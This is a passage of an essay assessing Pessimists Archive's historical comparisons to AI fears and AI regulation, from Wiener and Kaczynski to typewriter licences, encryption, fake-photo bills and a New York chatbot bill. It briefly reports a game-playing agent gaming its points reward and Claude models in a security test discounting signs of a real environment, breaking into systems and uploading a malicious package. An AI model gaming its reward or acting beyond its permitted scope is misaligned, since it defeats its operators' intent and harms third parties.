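These cases show that rejecting a technology can kill people, which campaigners for a pause should take seriously. They don't show how often it does, and accepting asbestos and leaded petrol killed people too. The Daily Beast also presents Harris as a fanatic for telling the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he would refuse an AI-made cure for cancer, the disease that killed his mother, if it came with "some demon" released into the world. Almost anybody would refuse on those terms. The weak point in his argument is his confidence that the cure would come with such a danger.

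### Norbert Wiener and Ted Kaczynski as early doomers

In a post on Pessimists Archive on 3 June 2023, Anslow calls Norbert Wiener "the original AI doomer". Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1959 speech, he recalled that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule people. Wiener said this hadn't happened, but machines were now advancing so fast that things were different. Anslow hears the same claim from today's experts. He writes that Wiener's prophecies didn't come true either, and adds drily that this time, like last time, it is different. Freethink reprinted the post as *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

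Wiener expected factories almost without workers to cause mass unemployment, and so far he has been wrong. He thought that if machines kept becoming more capable, they might come to dominate people, but he set no date. He was right when he warned, in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, that machines would do exactly what people asked, even when people had asked for the wrong thing.

A program can do what its makers asked without doing what they intended. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls an example that he and Dario Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, before they co-founded Anthropic. A program steering a boat in a video game earned points and was supposed to learn to win a race. Instead, it found a barrel that gave a high score, drove through it, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again. It never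 finished the race.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious cases, in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned, and found no attempt to hide it. These cases are much closer to what Wiener described in 1949 than to machines plotting against anybody.

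Anslow also quotes IBM's Arthur Samuel, who replied to Wiener that a machine has no will and "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The boat in one sense supports Samuel's claim, since its makers did put in the points, but the result still surprised them. Samuel ought to have seen this difficulty, because he had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he could.

One reader of the post replied that if people have worried about intelligent machines for so long, the worry is probably well founded. This is no better than the argument it answers, since people have expected the Last Judgement for much longer. The same reader argued more convincingly that Wiener underestimated how hard such machines would be to build and that nobody was close to one until now. If so, most of Wiener's warning went untested in the 1960s, and its failure to come true then is little evidence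 about the 2020s.

The archive's next example of a doomer was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society. After he died in prison on 10 June 2023, Pessimists Archive published a post on the passages about AI in his 1995 manifesto. He imagined people growing so dependent on machines that switching them off would be suicide, or a small elite using machines to rule everyone else. The archive's connection between Kaczynski and the pause letter had some basis. Taylor (2023), in *'He might not be wrong'*, reported that Musk, who signed the letter, had suggested Kaczynski might have been right about technology's effect on society.

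None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Kaczynski also worried about pollution, as the post acknowledges, and pollution is real. One reader said that "the ravings of the deranged are negligible evidence" either way, which seems right.

But the post also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Kaczynski's character. The argument is that if the danger is a few people controlling powerful AI, over-regulation would almost certainly make it worse. A firm with a large legal staff can comply with rules that would put a small firm out of business, and a government that decides who may train a model gains considerable power itself. Yudkowsky's plan, which would track every chip and keep air forces ready to enforce the rules, is especially open to this objection. The letter is much less open to it, because a halt to training models beyond GPT-4 would have restricted the few companies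 able to train them and left small developers unaffected.

Power over AI can also become concentrated without regulation. In his 2026 post on SATAN, Anslow regrets that network administrators in general can't use Mythos, which Anthropic had chosen to restrict, and likens it to the magic swords that only "the computer gods" may hold. "Almost certainly" is too strong for a risk that depends so much on which rules a government writes and what companies do without them.

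The post's other general claim is that "technological stasis is almost never the answer". A Pessimists Archive reader replied that pausing one dangerous technology isn't stasis. The reader argued that people could stop work on AI until safety research caught up and still make progress on fusion and organ printing, just as they can make progress without building better nuclear weapons. This answers the general claim but leaves open whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or organ printing.

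### What the label does

Wiener and Kaczynski had little in common beyond expecting trouble from intelligent machines. Wiener closed his 1949 draft by saying that people could "live a good life with the aid of the machines" if they were humble about it, whereas Kaczynski wanted to bring down the whole industrial system. Calling both of them AI doomers makes Wiener sound more hopeless than he was and associates everyone who shares his worry with a bomber.

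Weiss-Blatt at least defines a doomer. He invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has read too much science fiction, and believes that only he and a chosen few can prevent the disaster and that frightened people should give him money to do it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added that doomers ignore trade-offs. A person has to meet every criterion, and she finds that Harris and Yudkowsky do, while the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had asked whether he counted, does not. Wiener wouldn't count either. But under this definition somebody who predicts extinction and has evidence can't be a doomer, so anyone who applies the word has already decided that the evidence is worthless. In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt was still using the word for Yudkowsky and several others who appear in a documentary about AI.

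Some people call themselves doomers. Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, explains how he went from excited about AI to extremely worried. He agrees that automation has been good, and that eliminating 99 per cent of the jobs of 1790 did not produce mass unemployment. Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent and calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term. Neither man fits the image of someone who dislikes new things, and reminding them of past fears about the bicycle would not persuade them, since they already accept the history.

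Clark goes further and calls himself an optimist. He thinks the real technology pessimists are those who believe human-level AI is impossible. He expects it soon, and is "deeply afraid". He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds creatures instead of a pile of clothes. The comparison is a vivid reply to people who call the fear an illusion, but it can't show whether the danger is real. His example of the boat supports his case better. Critics such as the journalist Brian Merchant, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, would add that AI companies profit when people believe their products are frighteningly powerful. Clark's company does sell AI, but he also asks the public to force companies like his to publish more about their systems, which would be a roundabout way to advertise.

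### Later calls to slow down

Pause proposals have become more ambitious since 2023, and some now come from inside the industry. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" forecast, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it. About 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Clark. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

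McKenzie's point about lost lives is stronger against these proposals than against the letter. On the same invented figures, a ten-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths, so it is worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent would still accept the delay if it removed more than an eightieth of the risk, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand would have to refuse, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't be enough.

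Anslow has not made these proposals a theme of his newsletter. None of the posts listed on Pessimists Archive from April 2025 to November 2026 has a title about pausing or banning AI development. The post on SATAN and Mythos ends by asking whether there is a lesson in the story "or is it different this time?", but it doesn't discuss stopping AI development. The 2023 posts responded to a call for a six-month pause and an article in *Time*, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks of a bill in Congress.

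## The archive in arguments over AI regulation

Most proposals to regulate AI would let companies keep developing it but make them report what they are building, obtain a licence or pay for harm their products cause. Pessimists Archive has responded to such proposals with stories about old laws as well as old fears. A law can be bad even when the fear behind it is sensible, so it matters whether the old law and the AI rule have similar aims, cover similar people and work in similar ways.

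### Typewriter licences and Biden's executive order

In 1983 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania made typewriter owners apply to the police for permission to keep their machines. Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* lists the rules. Owners had to submit a sample of the machine's type, which would help the police trace an anti-government leaflet. The police refused people with a criminal record and anyone who posed "a danger to public order or state security". An owner who lost the licence had ten days to sell the machine to a state shop. The penalty for breaking the rules was a $240 fine and confiscation of the machine.

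The post dates from 2023, when licensing AI was under discussion. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Pessimists Archive says only that it would be "wise to consider this historical context" in debates about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

Ceaușescu's licensing of typewriters is an odd example of panic about a new technology, because typewriters had been on sale for about a century. His fear that people would use them to criticise him wasn't exaggerated either, since they did. The story is a warning that a government can use licences to silence people. That warning would apply to a law that let officials decide who may use a language model, but Altman was talking about the safety of models made by a handful of companies.

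Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group that Charles and David Koch founded, used the example against a different measure, President Biden's executive order on AI. Its *News round-up* from November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed the order, opens with the Romanian law, remarks that "some things never change" and credits Pessimists Archive with documenting people's fears of telegraphs, novels and bicycles. It then calls the order a strategy "driven by fear".

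Biden's order required companies training models with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. It didn't require anyone to get a licence, and people using a chatbot at home had nothing to report. The closest parallel to the Romanian type sample was a request for guidance on labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin. A label that shows only that a machine made a picture doesn't identify the person who asked for it, though a more detailed one could.

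Americans for Prosperity made the better objection that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry. That objection doesn't depend on any comparison to Ceaușescu. The newsletter also mentions that Biden's concern grew after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. This is funny and may reveal something about Biden, but it has no bearing on whether companies should share their test results.

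President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it. Americans for Prosperity had warned that the order could let other countries catch up with the United States. The order lasted less than fifteen months, too short to test that prediction.

### Encryption and the Mac as a "munition"

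Pessimists Archive's *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars* says that Biden tried to prohibit email encryption as a senator in 1991, which overstates what he did. Two of his bills contained a non-binding clause saying communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann took this as a threat and released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years looking into whether he had broken export rules, then dropped the case in 1996.

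Meanwhile the Clinton administration was promoting the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls but give the government a spare key. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip without the spare key working, which defeated its purpose. Pessimists Archive wrongly says he broke the chip's encryption. A French student did break the weakened encryption that Netscape had to use in the browser it shipped abroad. By 1996 the government had abandoned the chip, and in 1999 it agreed to relax the export rules.

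According to the post, readers should remember all this when governments pass laws in the name of "stopping people using AI for nefarious ends". Officials in both cases wanted to keep a useful technology from criminals and terrorists. But a spare key makes every user's messages less secure, whereas testing whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon does not make its other users less secure.

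Enforcement also differs, because Zimmermann could write PGP at home, while training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre that is hard to hide. The comparison works much better once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy them, as people copied PGP, and no government can recall the copies. The encryption story is therefore a good argument against banning models already in circulation, but a weak one against rules for training new ones.

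The FBI feared that criminals would use strong encryption, and they do. Most people accept this because encryption also protects their bank accounts and private messages.

Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, from January 2024, criticizes the computing threshold in Biden's order. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 passed one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second, so it fell under export controls dating from the Cold War. Apple advertised it as a weapon, surrounded by tanks. The post suggests that people may one day find the order's threshold as laughable as the old limit.

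The two thresholds measure different things. The limit on the Mac was a speed, and the limit in the order was a total of 10²⁶ calculations over the whole training of a model. At one gigaflop, a G4 would reach that total in

10²⁶ / 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 3 billion years.

The newer Mac that the post mentions, at 4,000 gigaflops, would need about 800,000 years. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, which the post misreports as a threshold for "integer operations".

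Still, a fixed threshold goes out of date. Computers get cheaper and programs become more efficient, so a number that covers only the largest companies today may later cover a university laboratory. Biden's order therefore required the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. The export restriction on the Mac was also brief, and it didn't stop Americans from buying one. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* says the government raised the limit to 6.5 gigaflops in January 2000, about five months after the launch. That is a fairly encouraging example of officials correcting an outdated rule.

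### The 1912 bill against fake photographs

In 1911 tourists in Washington could buy fake photographs of themselves with President Taft. A government lawyer ordered the trade to stop, though it was legal. Then police caught a fugitive wanted for people trafficking who had reportedly used such a picture to win his victims' trust. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* recounts that the Justice Department drafted a bill, which Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced in July 1912. The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show a fake photograph of anyone without that person's permission, with up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. The magazine *American Photography* warned that the bill would expose photographers to blackmail. The Senate apparently never voted on the bill.

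The post appeared in September 2024, the month California passed several laws against election deepfakes. Techdirt's *The 1912 War On Fake Photos* reprinted it to put the new laws in perspective, and said that a nearly identical fear had "gripped the world" in 1912. One American bill that never passed is weak evidence for that claim. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) also exaggerates in saying that the outrage nearly led to a national ban.

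Pessimists Archive found an 1891 report of a gang selling fake nude pictures of society women and a 1905 report of another gang using indecent trick photographs for blackmail. It says that Congress could have banned fake nudes over a century ago if the bill had not been so broad, and recommends that AI rules deal with "specific proven harms" instead of speculative ones. This suggests that Anslow favours some rules, or at least accepts them, since he treats fake nudes as a real harm that a well-drafted law could address. He doesn't endorse any particular bill, but the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, fits his description. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

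Anslow's account of why the 1912 bill failed is partly a guess. A photography magazine thought the bill was too broad, but nobody knows whether senators did. The bill also followed a real case of fraud, so the harm was not speculative. Waiting for proof is still sound advice for limited harms that a court can punish afterwards, but it would be a terrible policy for a danger that might kill millions of people the first time it happens.

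### Free legal advice on the radio

*Good Will Court* was a radio show in which people who often couldn't afford a lawyer described their troubles to real judges and lawyers, who advised them on air. It began on a New York station in 1935. NBC took it national in September 1936, with up to 15 cases a session and Chase & Sanborn coffee as its sponsor, according to OTRR's *Goodwill Court*. After lawyers' associations complained, a New York court ruled that lawyers who gave such advice over the radio were guilty of professional misconduct, and the show went off the air that December.

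Pessimists Archive's *New York Once Banned Free Legal Advice Over Radio* quotes a memorandum in which defenders of the radio show *Good Will Court* accused its opponents of acting for "the fancied benefit of some particular class". The defenders had interests of their own, since the memorandum came from lawyers for the sponsor, its advertising agency and the show's host, according to Heinl Radio Business Letter's *Sponsor Defends "Good Will Court" in Brief* (1936).

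Anslow published the post on 6 March 2026, nine days after a New York State Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on chatbots. The post's subtitle blames New York City, but it was a state bill. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have forbidden chatbot owners to let their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be illegal coming from an unlicensed person. It covered law, medicine and more than a dozen other fields. Anyone harmed could have sued the owner for damages, even if the chatbot had warned users that they were talking to a machine.

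Nicastro (2026) made the charge of incumbent protectionism in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The reasoning behind such a charge is that lawyers could lose a lot of income to chatbots, so they have a strong incentive to organise. Each client would save a smaller sum, and few clients lobby legislatures. Lawyers can't easily ask for a law to protect their fees, so they talk about danger to the public instead.

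There is some evidence for this suspicion. A committee of the New York State Bar Association, the state's main lawyers' association, supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). But the committee also thought the bill too broad, warned that it might deter legitimate uses of AI and asked for separate rules for each profession, beginning where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. That approach would probably have freed interior designers from the bill sooner than lawyers, so the suspicion remains.

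Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, defended it as consumer protection. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she says that chatbots have given users false medical licence numbers, which would be a crime if a person did it. She also says the bill would still let people ask for general information and advice, as long as the chatbot didn't present itself as a licensed professional. The original text didn't contain that condition and mentioned impersonation only in its title. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) criticised the bill for this but agreed that chatbots posing as lawyers were a real problem.

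The practical effect is harder to judge. People could sue only for actual damages, so correct advice would rarely have cost a company anything. But a company can't know in advance which answers will be correct, so the safest course would have been to refuse legal questions. That would have hurt people with no lawyer to turn to. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get little or no help with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. But these people are also the least able to notice when a chatbot has invented a court ruling.

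In May 2026 the sponsors rewrote the bill. The amended text from the New York State Senate would forbid operators only from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It drops the right to sue, and the state's attorney general would enforce it with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, as the year's session ended, without a vote by the full Senate. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature returns to it.

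Anslow's comparison fits only the first version of the bill, which could have cut people off from free advice as the 1936 ruling did. The second version would let a chatbot explain the law as long as it didn't claim to be a lawyer. Even the first version differed from the ruling in an important way, because the advisers on *Good Will Court* were qualified judges and lawyers. The public had little reason to doubt their competence, so protectionism explains the ruling more naturally than it explains the bill.

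Regulators can also protect consumers without a ban. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Mondaq's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* notes that such companies could face liability even if New York never passes its bill.

### Technopanics, state laws and the case of the car

Some policy analysts call alarm about new inventions a technopanic. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, document what they consider extreme rhetoric about AI. Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute, where Anslow is a fellow. The paper defines technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to media or technologies. This definition applies whether or not the danger is real, so it would also cover campaigns against asbestos. Calling the response to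 AI a technopanic in this sense therefore gives legislators no reason to vote against a bill to regulate it.

Since 2025 the main dispute in the United States has been over whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court. States have kept regulating anyway. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in October that New York was adopting wider restrictions on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to protect children. Past panics are little help in deciding whether states or the federal government should write the rules, and of the posts on the Pessimists Archive newsletter's list from April 2025 to November 2026, only the one about radio refers to a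 current AI bill in its title or subtitle.

The archive's examples may also mislead people about whether rules are worth having. Early fears about many technologies, such as cars and aircraft, look silly now partly because people fixed the problems, as they did with chauffeur's wrist. Supporters of regulation can point out that rules helped to make these technologies fairly safe. In 1966, when Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 2023 the figure was about 1.3. The US road safety agency estimated in 2015 that seat belts, airbags and other safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960.

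Regulation doesn't deserve all the credit. The death rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, before the federal standards, partly because roads and cars improved, though state traffic laws also helped. Carmakers introduced some of the safety features before they were required to. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had saved no lives overall because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Most later research has found that this effect is smaller than he claimed. Some early rules were also as silly as anything in the archive. From 1865 British law required a person to walk ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle, at first carrying a red flag.

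Aviation is the better example because American aviation companies themselves asked for federal safety standards in the 1920s. They doubted that the business could grow while people thought flying was deadly. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and inspections for aircraft. US passenger airlines later went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. The 1926 licences helped persuade people to fly, whereas Americans for Prosperity described Biden's order as putting a "cage" around AI.

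Aviation authorities learned much of what they know by investigating crashes. Regulators can learn about deepfakes and bad legal advice in a similar way, by seeing what goes wrong and changing the rules. They couldn't do this after a disaster that nobody survived, so rules to prevent one would have to rely on earlier evidence, such as the safety tests that Biden's order made companies report.
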